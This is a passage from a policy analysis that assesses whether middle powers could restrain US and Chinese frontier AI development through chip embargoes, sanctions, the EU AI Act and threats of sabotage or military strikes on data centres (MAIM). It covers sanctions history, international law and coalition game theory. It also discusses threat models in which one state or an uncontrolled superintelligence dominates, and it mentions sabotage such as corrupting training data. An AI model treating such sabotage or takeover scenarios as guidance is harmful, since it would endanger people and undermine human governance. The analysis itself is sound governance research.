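| EU, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 29.9% | 9.3% |
| The EU and those five countries, plus India | 33.1% | 26.7% |
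| The EU and those five countries, plus Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 33.8% | 21.1% |
| EU and India | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| For comparison: United States and China | 42.3% | 21.2% |

A coalition of the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would be about 880 million people short. India alone could make up the difference. Without India, the coalition would need at least four more countries, even if it recruited the most populous ones available.

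Adding more rich countries would hardly help. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), all advanced economies except the United States together account for 24.8 per cent of world GDP, adjusted for price differences, but only 9.6 per cent of world population. India accounts for 8.2 per cent of GDP on that measure and 18.2 per cent of population.

The threshold is a poor measure of a coalition's power over AI. The five main hardware suppliers could stop most new AI chips from reaching the United States and China, but they would fail both of its tests. The EU and India would pass both without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, so their agreement would take effect while TSMC was still shipping chips to American companies. A third condition, requiring members to control certain stages of chip production, would fix this but give each of the five suppliers a veto over the start of the agreement.

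### What a trade war would cost each side

The United States depends less on exports than most countries do. According to the IMF, it accounted for 9.9 per cent of the world's exports in 2025, but about 26 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates. China had 11.7 per cent of exports and 16.5 per cent of GDP, so it is more exposed than the United States but still less than the world average.

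In 2024 the United States sold roughly $1 trillion of goods to the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India, or about 3.5 per cent of American GDP. China sold them roughly $1.1 trillion, or about 6 per cent of its GDP. These totals leave out services and the profits of foreign subsidiaries, which matter especially to American technology companies, but exporters could find new buyers for some of the goods. Losing all this trade at once would probably cause a recession in either country, though both governments have endured recessions.

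Some members would lose far more. In 2024, Canada's goods exports to the United States were worth about 18 per cent of Canadian GDP, while American goods exports to Canada were worth about 1.2 per cent of American GDP. The coalition could compensate Canada for part of this loss, but its other members would be losing American and Chinese customers too.

The leading AI companies earn a lot abroad. Alphabet, Google's parent company, received 29 per cent of its 2024 revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and another 16 per cent from Asia and the Pacific. Most of this came from advertising, which an import ban on AI services might not cover. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. That figure measures use rather than revenue, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses.

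A ban on AI services could also free chips for research, since developers would no longer need them to serve foreign customers. If the coalition had also stopped deliveries of new chips, computing time would be scarce, and American customers would probably buy much of what foreigners no longer could. Each measure would therefore partly offset the other. The ban would hurt developers most if they had plenty of chips but needed foreign revenue to pay for them.

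Members would give up access to the best AI models. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht argues that most countries without their own frontier models already risk bearing AI's dangers while getting few of its benefits. Members could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded, but these would fall behind newer ones. Brookings sees the best opportunity for middle powers in AI for factories, transport and other physical systems, where American platforms are less entrenched. Those systems would not replace the general-purpose models that members' businesses now use.

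Trade pressure may also weaken with time. Amadori and co-authors expect middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of their home economies. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If so, a coalition that waited for a crisis before acting would have less to bargain with.

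### Market access and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most important attempt so far to influence foreign AI developers through market access. It has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. If a model offered in the EU was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must generally assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

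Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet these obligations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Leicht, otherwise a critic of the Act, calls that chapter a very effective tool. He is less sure that it achieves much beyond California's transparency law, SB 53, given the effort it took.

American pressure began before the rules applied, when the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code in April 2025. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

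The delay had other causes besides pressure from Washington. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and dozens of European business leaders, including the heads of ASML and the French AI company Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The proposal also left the main obligations for frontier models in place. So the delay is only moderate evidence that American threats can defeat European AI rules. A bigger worry for the coalition is that the EU wavered over rules that cost American companies far less than a halt would.

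Market access also gives governments little control over models that developers never sell. A company can train a powerful model and use it to improve its next one without releasing either. AI that automates AI research, which Amadori and co-authors fear most, would be especially valuable to its developer in this way. An import ban could reduce the money available for such work, but would give members no say over how the company used its own models.

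### How often sanctions work

*Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion* (Millar and Tilahun, 2026) describes sanctions as an increasingly common tool of major powers and international organisations. Frequent use does not mean that sanctions usually succeed.

The best-known study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg (2007), examined 204 episodes since the First World War and counted 34 per cent as successes. It scored each episode from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted the episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. An episode could therefore count as a success even if the country got only part of what it wanted and other pressure helped.

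Sanctions succeeded in 51 per cent of cases where the goal was modest, such as freeing a prisoner, but in about 30 per cent where the goal was a major policy change or weakening a country's military. Ending a frontier AI programme that a government considers vital to its security would be a major policy change.

The political scientist Robert Pape thinks even these rates are much too high. In 1997 he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that the use or threat of military force had settled 18 of the others. Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace force, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions had helped.

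Both counts may miss successful threats. Daniel Drezner has argued that governments often give in before sanctions begin, so a list of imposed sanctions overrepresents governments that resist. This pattern would favour the proposed agreement, which relies on penalties announced in advance. But a threat works best when the target believes it, and a new coalition of countries that depend on the United States for defence would have trouble convincing Washington that it would impose the penalties.

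The historical success rates are also a poor guide to how a coalition would fare against both superpowers, because the countries imposing sanctions have usually had much larger economies than their targets. The coalition in the table that includes India has a GDP about four-fifths that of the United States and China combined, and only about 1.3 times that of the United States alone.

### Russia and Iran

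The sanctions on Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 show how hard it can be to coerce a major power even with a large economic advantage. The G7 and the EU, which led the sanctions, have about 52 per cent of world GDP, compared with about 2 per cent for Russia. The sanctions froze around $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, cut major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system and restricted exports of chips and other technology to Russia.

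In April 2022 the IMF expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by little more than 1 per cent and grew in each of the next two years, helped by military spending and oil sales. The sanctions made weapons production more expensive and probably slowed it, but Russian forces were still fighting in Ukraine four years later.

Russia could adapt to sanctions because large economies stayed outside the coalition. China supplied goods that Western companies no longer sold, and India became a major buyer of Russian oil. In June 2026 the EU was considering sanctions on Indian companies, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The EU's previous measures against third-country companies had mainly targeted China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia. The EU was also finalising a trade agreement with India, which gave it a reason to be cautious. India, the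 country that could most easily bring the middle-power agreement into force, has refused to cut trade with Russia, a much smaller target than the United States or China.

The Russian sanctions did not test full isolation. European countries kept buying Russian gas because they needed it, and the EU's ban on seaborne crude oil began only in December 2022. Governments in the proposed coalition would face similar pressure to exempt American cloud services, software and payment systems. An embargo with those exemptions would spare the American companies whose profits pay for much of AI development.

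Isolating the United States and China at once could also bring them closer together. Each could buy from the other some of what it had lost, and the United States might relax its own chip controls if American companies urgently needed Chinese parts or customers. Their rivalry would limit this trade, but their combined economy is almost 20 times the size of Russia's.

Iran is a closer comparison in one respect, because the sanctions aimed to restrain a dangerous technology. Iran faced years of American sanctions, and in August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began the process that restored UN sanctions as well. Gibson Dunn's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) describes severe economic strain and growing unrest in Iran. Iran and the United States agreed on a framework for new negotiations only in June 2026, after a war. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU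 Is a Welcome Step*, Iran has gained irreversible knowledge about producing nuclear fuel since the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal.

AI developers could keep learning while sanctions were in force. If a government gave in after three years, its researchers would still know whatever improvements they had found. The coalition would therefore need sanctions to work quickly, whereas many sanctions campaigns rely on slowly wearing the target down.

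### A government that would accept any loss

A reader challenged the proposal, telling Amadori that American or Chinese leaders would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage if they believed superintelligence was two to five years away.

A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose isolation cost a country a tenth of its annual output for three years, or 0.3 years of output in total. A government that valued a decisive advantage at ten years of output would accept this cost if continuing AI development raised its chance of gaining that advantage by more than 3 percentage points.

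The result changes if the government also fears losing control of AI. Suppose it thinks continuing adds 10 percentage points to its chance of success but 8 points to the risk of a catastrophe whose losses would equal the gains from success. The expected benefit is then 0.2 years of output, and a loss of 0.3 years of output from sanctions could persuade it to stop. Further evidence that AI is dangerous might influence such a government more than another round of sanctions.

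Amadori accepts much of the objection. He says it is why the agreement includes more extreme measures, such as the self-defence clause, and he doubts that countries could organise quickly enough to avoid using any of the penalties. He thinks that even if the situation were already bad, severe economic measures could slow the superpowers' AI programmes while middle powers prepared to deter them militarily.

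His reply changes the purpose of the sanctions from persuading a government to stop developing AI to delaying its progress. But most of that delay would come from withholding chips and machines. Once developers could not buy new chips, having less money would slow them only a little more, and a government could give its AI companies priority over the rest of the economy. Full isolation would therefore make the coalition's policy much more expensive but probably would not add much delay.

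Economic pressure would be more likely to work if it began early, as Amadori and co-authors acknowledge, but treaties take time. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took almost two years. Even on the faster schedule, an agreement opened in early 2027 would take effect only around the end of 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers. Governments could move faster in an emergency, but by then the United States and China might also be more determined to continue.

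### Picking members off one at a time

The same reader objected that members might formally agree to share the cost of retaliation, but Washington could still threaten or bargain with each of them separately. The first member to leave could get especially good terms.

The United States could use access to AI as a bargaining tool against a restraint coalition. In a draft letter, the State Department says it would exclude countries from Pax Silica if they also joined China's AI framework, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Washington could make the same threat to coalition members, and offer better access to models and chips to those that left.

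Amadori called this a good point and said he and his co-authors had not had time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that left. Above all, he thinks member governments would have to be deeply convinced of the danger, because weaker motives would be easy to undermine.

Heavy trade penalties would work for some members but not others. EU countries sell more than half of their exported goods to one another, so the threat of losing that trade could outweigh almost anything the United States offered or threatened. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it would lose more exports if the United States stopped buying from it than if every other country did. The coalition would have to offer Canada something besides trade, or accept that it might leave.

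Amadori argues that coalition members would be harder to bribe if their leaders believed that even the best outcome of the race would leave the United States in complete control of their countries. They would have little reason to trust an American promise, since nobody could enforce it after the race.

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a different plan that might appeal to the same middle-power leaders. Their countries would secure access to frontier AI, strengthen their bargaining position by building things such as factories, robots and semiconductors, and later use that position to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. Nobody yet knows how to give such a guarantee reliably, let alone prove to a foreign government that it will last. If the United States found a way, it could offer coalition members some of the security they had joined to get.

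## Sabotage and military threats

If trade penalties failed, members of the middle-power agreement could claim a right of self-defence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known argument for using force against AI projects. The paper mainly concerns the United States and China, and its argument applies much less well to other states.

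### Why states might threaten AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could overpower every rival, perhaps even by making the rivals' nuclear weapons useless. If the country lost control of the AI, its rivals would still be in danger. Rivals would therefore threaten to disable the project before it reached either point, starting with covert sabotage and escalating if necessary to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

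The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a nuclear power deters by threatening to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM would act first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) liken MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They think the threat is useful even if a rival carries on, because the rival would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres and might avoid the riskiest methods.

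In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the argument into three claims, with China making the threats, and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

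For most third countries, the last two probabilities would be far lower. Delaney thinks Washington might back down partly because Beijing could limit its own AI in return. France could not make a comparable offer, and an American government that gave in to France would still have to worry about China. If the second probability were 10 per cent for France and the third 30 per cent, the product would be about 2 per cent. Those inputs are guesses, but only very optimistic ones would bring the product back to 25 per cent.

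A state that threatens to sabotage or attack an AI project must be able to tell when the project has become dangerous, seriously damage it, and survive the consequences.

### Knowing when a project crosses the line

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at AI systems that do all the work of AI research without people. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would leave time to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that such a late line leaves almost no margin for error. Developers also automate research gradually, and no single step may seem to justify an attack. Anthropic, for example, automated much more of its research during 2026 without any obvious moment for an ultimatum.

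A foreign government would also have to detect this. It could threaten to attack unless inspections were allowed, but as MIRI points out, without inspections it would not know when to make the threat.

Britain probably has the best view of American AI development of any third country, because its AI Security Institute already tests American models, but the companies could stop cooperating. The American government also relies on voluntary cooperation. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes an executive order asking developers to let American agencies test models for 30 days before release. Such tests could miss a model that a company used only for its own research. British spies could try to fill the gap, but Britain would risk losing the American intelligence it relies on. Russia also has capable spies, and it wouldn't face that risk because it has no such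 partnership with the United States.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold. But ambiguity works best when no one doubts that the state is willing to act. An American official who did not know where France had drawn its line might well conclude that France would not act at all.

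### Reaching the project

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy to disrupt. Data centres are hard to put underground because they are large and hot, and most laboratories have lax security.

Iran has shown that a middle power can hit data centres. On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes this as probably the first direct military attack on a large American cloud company. The Emirati sites were still not working normally on 11 March, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

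But Iran was already at war, and it struck neighbouring countries rather than the United States, where most AI compute is. American companies went on releasing stronger models throughout the year. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that not even the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. France and Britain have much smaller conventional forces, and their ballistic missiles carry only nuclear warheads. They would have very little to threaten either power with that goes beyond a cyberattack but stops short of nuclear war.

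Cyberattacks would probably only delay AI development. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, likely affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run was sabotaged could return to an earlier saved version. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing but not stopping them. Third countries would also risk retaliation from the states with the best AI for hacking. Chatham House reports that advances in AI already make middle powers anxious about their own cybersecurity.

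Sabotage would do more harm during an embargo. Suppose an attack destroyed half of a country's AI compute, far more than most third countries could destroy by any means short of nuclear war. If the remaining compute grew 2.6-fold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers would regain their former effective compute in about four months. If an embargo cut off all new chips, they would need between seven and eight months.

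The targets could also become harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting data centres takes a lot of time and money, and that a state that did so while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The expense would slow developers a little, but inspectors under any later treaty would struggle to find chips that developers had scattered and hidden.

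### Surviving the response

Seven states besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons. The table shows the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of their usable warheads in January 2025.

| State | Warheads | Main tie to the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,300 | Relies on China for trade and technology |
| France | 290 | NATO ally of the United States |
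| United Kingdom | 225 | NATO ally; draws its missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy |
| India | 180 | Defence partner of the United States; disputed border with China |
| Pakistan | 170 | Buys most of its weapons from China |
| Israel | 90 | Relies on American weapons and military aid |
| North Korea | 50 | Defence treaty with China |

Only Russia could threaten both the United States and China without fearing a strike that would destroy it and leave it unable to retaliate in kind. It might also be the most willing to make such threats. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in its position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. But Russia would be a strange partner for the European and Asian democracies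 likely to form the core of a coalition, since most of them are helping Ukraine fight it. It would also hesitate to attack China, its most important supplier.

India could threaten China, but its missiles cannot reach the United States. France and Britain could in principle threaten both, although the United States helps maintain Britain's missiles. NATO's founding treaty also treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, so if France or Britain attacked American data centres, other members such as Germany and the Netherlands would owe the United States help.

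The five main hardware suppliers have no nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and South Korea have capable armed forces, but these states depend on American protection and would lose it most quickly by threatening American territory.

### The self-defence clause

Amadori and co-authors propose that coalition members recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. In extreme cases, a member could then claim self-defence and strike first.

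*Article XII* from If Anyone Builds It, a draft treaty clause with the same purpose, sets detailed limits on force. Before using force, a member would need credible evidence and, except in an emergency, would have to try peaceful measures, including an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could use only necessary and proportionate force, could not annex territory or change a government, and would have to state publicly when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

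The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the target consents, the Security Council authorises it, or they are defending themselves. The United States and China would not consent, and each can veto a Council resolution. That leaves self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think this also covers an attack that is about to happen. They often use the standard that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

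AI research would almost certainly fail that test. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. A coalition would have no better case against China or the United States. In the nearest precedent, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

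The clause could not change this by itself. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the Charter overrides any treaty obligation that conflicts with it. Members could agree not to condemn one another's attacks, but the United States and China could still treat an attack as aggression and respond in self-defence.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms on the use of force to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do, and regard an attempt to dominate the world with it as a possible act of war. Those norms may already be weakening. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the United States stopped even pretending to comply with the law in its 2026 war on Iran. But middle powers rely on those norms more than superpowers do, and would have more to lose if any state could attack a foreign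 research programme it feared.

Covert sabotage is easier to defend legally. Corn and Jensen think that most cyber operations, including those that corrupt an AI system's training data, would fall short of a use of force. But international law also forbids states to coerce one another over matters that each may decide for itself, and whether an operation is coercive depends partly on its purpose. To deter anyone, a coalition would have to announce that it wanted to make the United States and China stop, and that announcement would be strong evidence of coercion.

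### Deterrence led from Europe

One proposal for deterrence by several sovereign states combines threats with an offer to cooperate. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute into a few monitored sites, far from cities. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could order a shutdown, and states with the necessary weapons could destroy a site as a last resort. The plan would work only if the United States and China joined, and it relies on France, Britain and the EU to press them to do so.

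The European states would declare that AI development beyond certain thresholds threatens everyone's security unless it happens within a cooperative framework. They would not single out any country, would leave the thresholds partly vague, and would warn of responses ranging from market restrictions to cyberattacks, sabotage and, at the extreme, missile strikes. France and Britain would also make their nuclear forces harder to disable. The warnings are partly meant to shock foreign publics and analysts into taking the danger seriously.

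The proposal argues that a limited French strike would probably not provoke an American nuclear response, since France could do enormous damage in return and Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without Russia responding with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was resisting an invasion, and the United States would have many other ways to respond, from conventional attacks to cutting off trade and technology. The author doubts that France would act before AI had automated much of AI research, and is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

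Leicht doubts the middle-power agreement partly because it involves threatening to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure, which he thinks would leave members no safe way to back out. The European proposal would require similar threats.

### Whether force would help a coalition

Mazarr fears that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs that nobody can read reliably. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, but says that a state might have to fire missiles at a data centre to uphold it, and so risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM between the United States and China, which might attack each other's projects anyway, but a much weaker one for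 France, Britain or India, because they would be adding threats that might otherwise never exist.

Each additional state that can decide on its own to attack also raises the risk of a mistaken attack. If each had a 1 per cent chance a year of attacking by mistake, the risk of at least one mistaken attack over five years would be about 5 per cent with one such state and 22 per cent with five.

A secret attack could also be blamed on the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if the target cannot tell who sabotaged its project. But if Britain secretly sabotaged a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would probably suspect Washington first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer restraint if it could rely on the other to hold back too. If Beijing wrongly blamed Washington for an attack, that could destroy the trust that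 mutual restraint requires.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could make preventive war less likely by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. For example, it could write respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Patell and Guest admit that rivals might not trust such promises to outlast a great increase in American power. Even if rivals trusted them, the United States could go on developing AI as fast as before.

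Attacks by a third-country coalition would add at most some months to the delay caused by an embargo, and would risk war with the United States, China or both. Threats of attack would add little if neither power believed them, and might lead both to put their AI programmes under military protection.

Nuclear weapons could be more useful for protecting coalition members from retaliation. In July 2025 France and Britain declared that they would both respond to any extreme threat to Europe, and the EU is working out how its own mutual-defence clause would operate, according to AFP's *EU preps 'blueprint' for mutual aid clause amid Trump worries* (2026). If these promises became credible enough to replace some American protection, the Netherlands and Germany could withhold machines and optics with less fear of being left exposed to Russia. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have no comparable alternative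 to American protection.

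## Whether enough states would join and stay

Members could end American and Chinese retaliation against them by leaving the coalition. Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental treaties, where each country benefits from what the others do and would rather not do its share.

### Why larger groups lose members

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) models identical countries that each decide whether to join an agreement. Suppose a country that restrains itself loses 6 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. If only one country restrains itself, it has a net loss of 4. If *k* countries do, each of them gets a net 2*k* − 6, and each country outside gets the full 2*k*.

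| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get, if the rest carried on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 14 | 18 |

Three members only break even, so four is the smallest group that gains. A group of four is also stable. If one member left, the other three would gain nothing by continuing and would stop, so the country that left would get 0 instead of 2. A member of a group of five could leave and get 8 instead of 4, because the other four would continue. The stable size is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit.

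In a world of 20 such countries, full cooperation would be worth 680 in total, but the stable group of four produces only 136. Barrett also finds that the stable group shrinks as cooperation becomes more valuable. If the benefit were 0.5 instead of 2, thirteen countries would join, but each would gain only 0.5. He gets these results even when he assumes that members always keep their promises, because a sovereign state may decline to join.

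Real countries differ greatly in how much they could do to restrain AI development. Most members of a third-country coalition would bear a cost and produce almost no benefit by switching off their own data centres. The five main hardware suppliers could produce a large benefit.

Barrett's reasoning is fairly encouraging about Taiwan. His group of four is stable because any departure would end the arrangement, and Taiwan's departure would nearly end the delay, since TSMC could resume shipments within weeks. A Taiwanese government that wanted the delay could therefore not leave and still benefit from it, as Germany could, because the Dutch embargo would continue without Germany. But Taiwan would stay only if it valued the delay more than American protection.

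### Restraint as a weakest-link good

The model assumes that each country's restraint adds the same amount to the total. Some shared benefits depend instead on whoever contributes least, and economists call these weakest-link goods. Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in 1983 with the example of an island whose inhabitants each maintain a stretch of sea wall. The island floods if the sea rises above the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Smallpox eradication was similar because the virus could have spread again from any country that still had it. The campaign therefore had to continue until it had dealt with the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977.

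If one developer could build a superintelligence that endangers everyone, AI restraint is a weakest-link good, meaning that the least restrained developer determines the outcome. The leading candidates are in the United States and China. Delay is different, because slowing the leading developers by a year helps even if they continue afterwards.

Countries have less reason to free-ride on a weakest-link good, because a country that defects while everyone else holds back destroys something it also values. It would defect only if it thought it could build superintelligence safely and gain from being first, or if it expected someone else to defect anyway.

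That second worry grows with the number of participants. In an experiment published in 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had people repeatedly choose an effort level from 1 to 7, and paid them largely according to the lowest choice in their group. Groups of 14 to 16 people fell to the lowest level within a few rounds, while most pairs settled on the highest. Unlike governments, the players could not talk to one another, but the result is still a reason to prefer agreements that depend on few participants.

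An embargo on hardware needs few participants because each chokepoint has few suppliers. This makes an embargo easier to organize than a worldwide halt, but it lets the United States and China concentrate their retaliation on a handful of governments.

### What climate clubs suggest

Penalties can make staying outside an agreement less attractive. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) simulates a club whose members set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions and tests 44 versions of the club, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. For each version, it searches for a membership in which no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

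Without a tariff, no region joins. With a carbon price of $25, a 3 per cent tariff is enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, the tariff must be about 5 per cent. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff does not persuade every region to join, because many would rather pay it than cut their emissions so deeply. Across all the versions with a tariff, the United States joins 70 per cent of the time and China 63 per cent.

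Nordhaus examines the American decision at a $25 carbon price, with all the other rich countries already members. Joining makes the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4 per cent tariff.

A club to restrain AI development would be much harder to enforce than the climate club Nordhaus modeled. The tariffs in his model benefit the countries that charge them, whereas suppliers would lose their best customers under a chip embargo. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and wants countries to amend trade law to forbid retaliation.

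The penalties in the model are also small. With the 4 per cent tariff, staying out of the club costs the United States $15.6 billion a year (at 2011 prices) in trade losses. Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. A demand to halt AI development is therefore more like the $100 carbon price in Nordhaus's model, which many countries reject whatever the tariff.

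A newer simulation does allow outsiders to retaliate with tariffs. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), Farrokhi and Lashkaripour look for the highest carbon price at which every other country still joins the club once a founding group has formed it. They try three founding groups: the EU alone, the EU with the United States, and the EU with both the United States and China.

All three clubs end up with every country as a member, but those with weaker founders have to set a lower carbon price. If the United States and China are both founders, the club can set a price of $89 a ton and achieve 68 per cent of the emissions cut that would be best for the world. Without China as a founder, the price falls to $53. With the EU as the only founder, the club achieves 33 per cent of the best cut.

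This is the most encouraging result for a third-country coalition, because the EU brings in both powers after they initially stay out. But the EU achieves only about half the cut it could with them as founders. An AI coalition might likewise obtain inspections or reporting rules but not a halt. The model also limits retaliation to trade, while Washington could withdraw military protection or access to AI.

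*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026), which supports such clubs, concedes that success may depend on the United States joining, or at least not taking countermeasures.

Starting a club is a separate problem. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination game, in which a country is better off joining if it expects many others to join, but not if it expects few. Nordhaus offers no clear account of how a club would attract enough members to make joining worthwhile. The middle-power agreement is meant to solve this by taking effect only when enough countries have signed.

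### What analysts advise middle powers to do

Most analysts who advise middle powers on AI want them to have more of it. Chatham House describes four paths, none of which involves restraining the superpowers: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, sharing resources with similar countries, and hedging among several suppliers.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that mid-sized economies should build frontier AI together, because buying American or Chinese systems makes them dependent on governments that can cut them off, and avoiding those systems leaves them behind economically and militarily. It proposes pooling computing power, data and researchers, and points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

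Abecassis and colleagues expect frontier models to give their owners more bargaining power in future negotiations about AI. That might eventually help a coalition seeking restraint. But in the meantime, the project would add another frontier developer to the race, and its members would have spent billions on work that a halt would end.

Brookings proposes a more modest plan in which countries would share major training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, but each would control its own applications. Governments would promise to buy the results, which would give companies a dependable market. Brookings thinks a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. Even then, members would rely on American hardware. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

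Brookings expects even this plan to provoke the United States. The US government might attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part, or impose trade measures on semiconductors. A coalition that tried to halt American AI development would probably face a harsher response.

Tom Davidson of Forethought advises middle powers to use the chokepoints as leverage, helping the United States stay ahead of China in return for continued access to frontier AI. To make that demand credible, he says, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. If the United States still seemed to be heading for total dominance, they should demand a pause. Davidson warns that Washington might refuse.

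This plan would work against restraint for most of its duration. Middle powers would keep supplying American developers in exchange for access, and carrying out the threat would speed up Chinese developers. But the plan also encourages governments to protect their positions in the supply chain and treat them as leverage, as a restraint coalition would also need them to do.

In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht explains why some middle powers might want to slow AI even if they were not worried about superintelligence. A country that has missed out on AI's economic benefits may do best by holding back the AI transformation through export restrictions, regulation and sabotage. Leicht presents this as a danger and hopes that better access to AI will prevent it.

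He also thinks most of these governments underestimate how fast AI is advancing. When the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers that determined how many advanced chips they could import, the affected governments hardly reacted in public. Governments that did not contest limits on their own chip access seem unlikely to organise an embargo soon. A sudden economic shock could change that, though it would not give them the deep conviction Amadori thinks members need.

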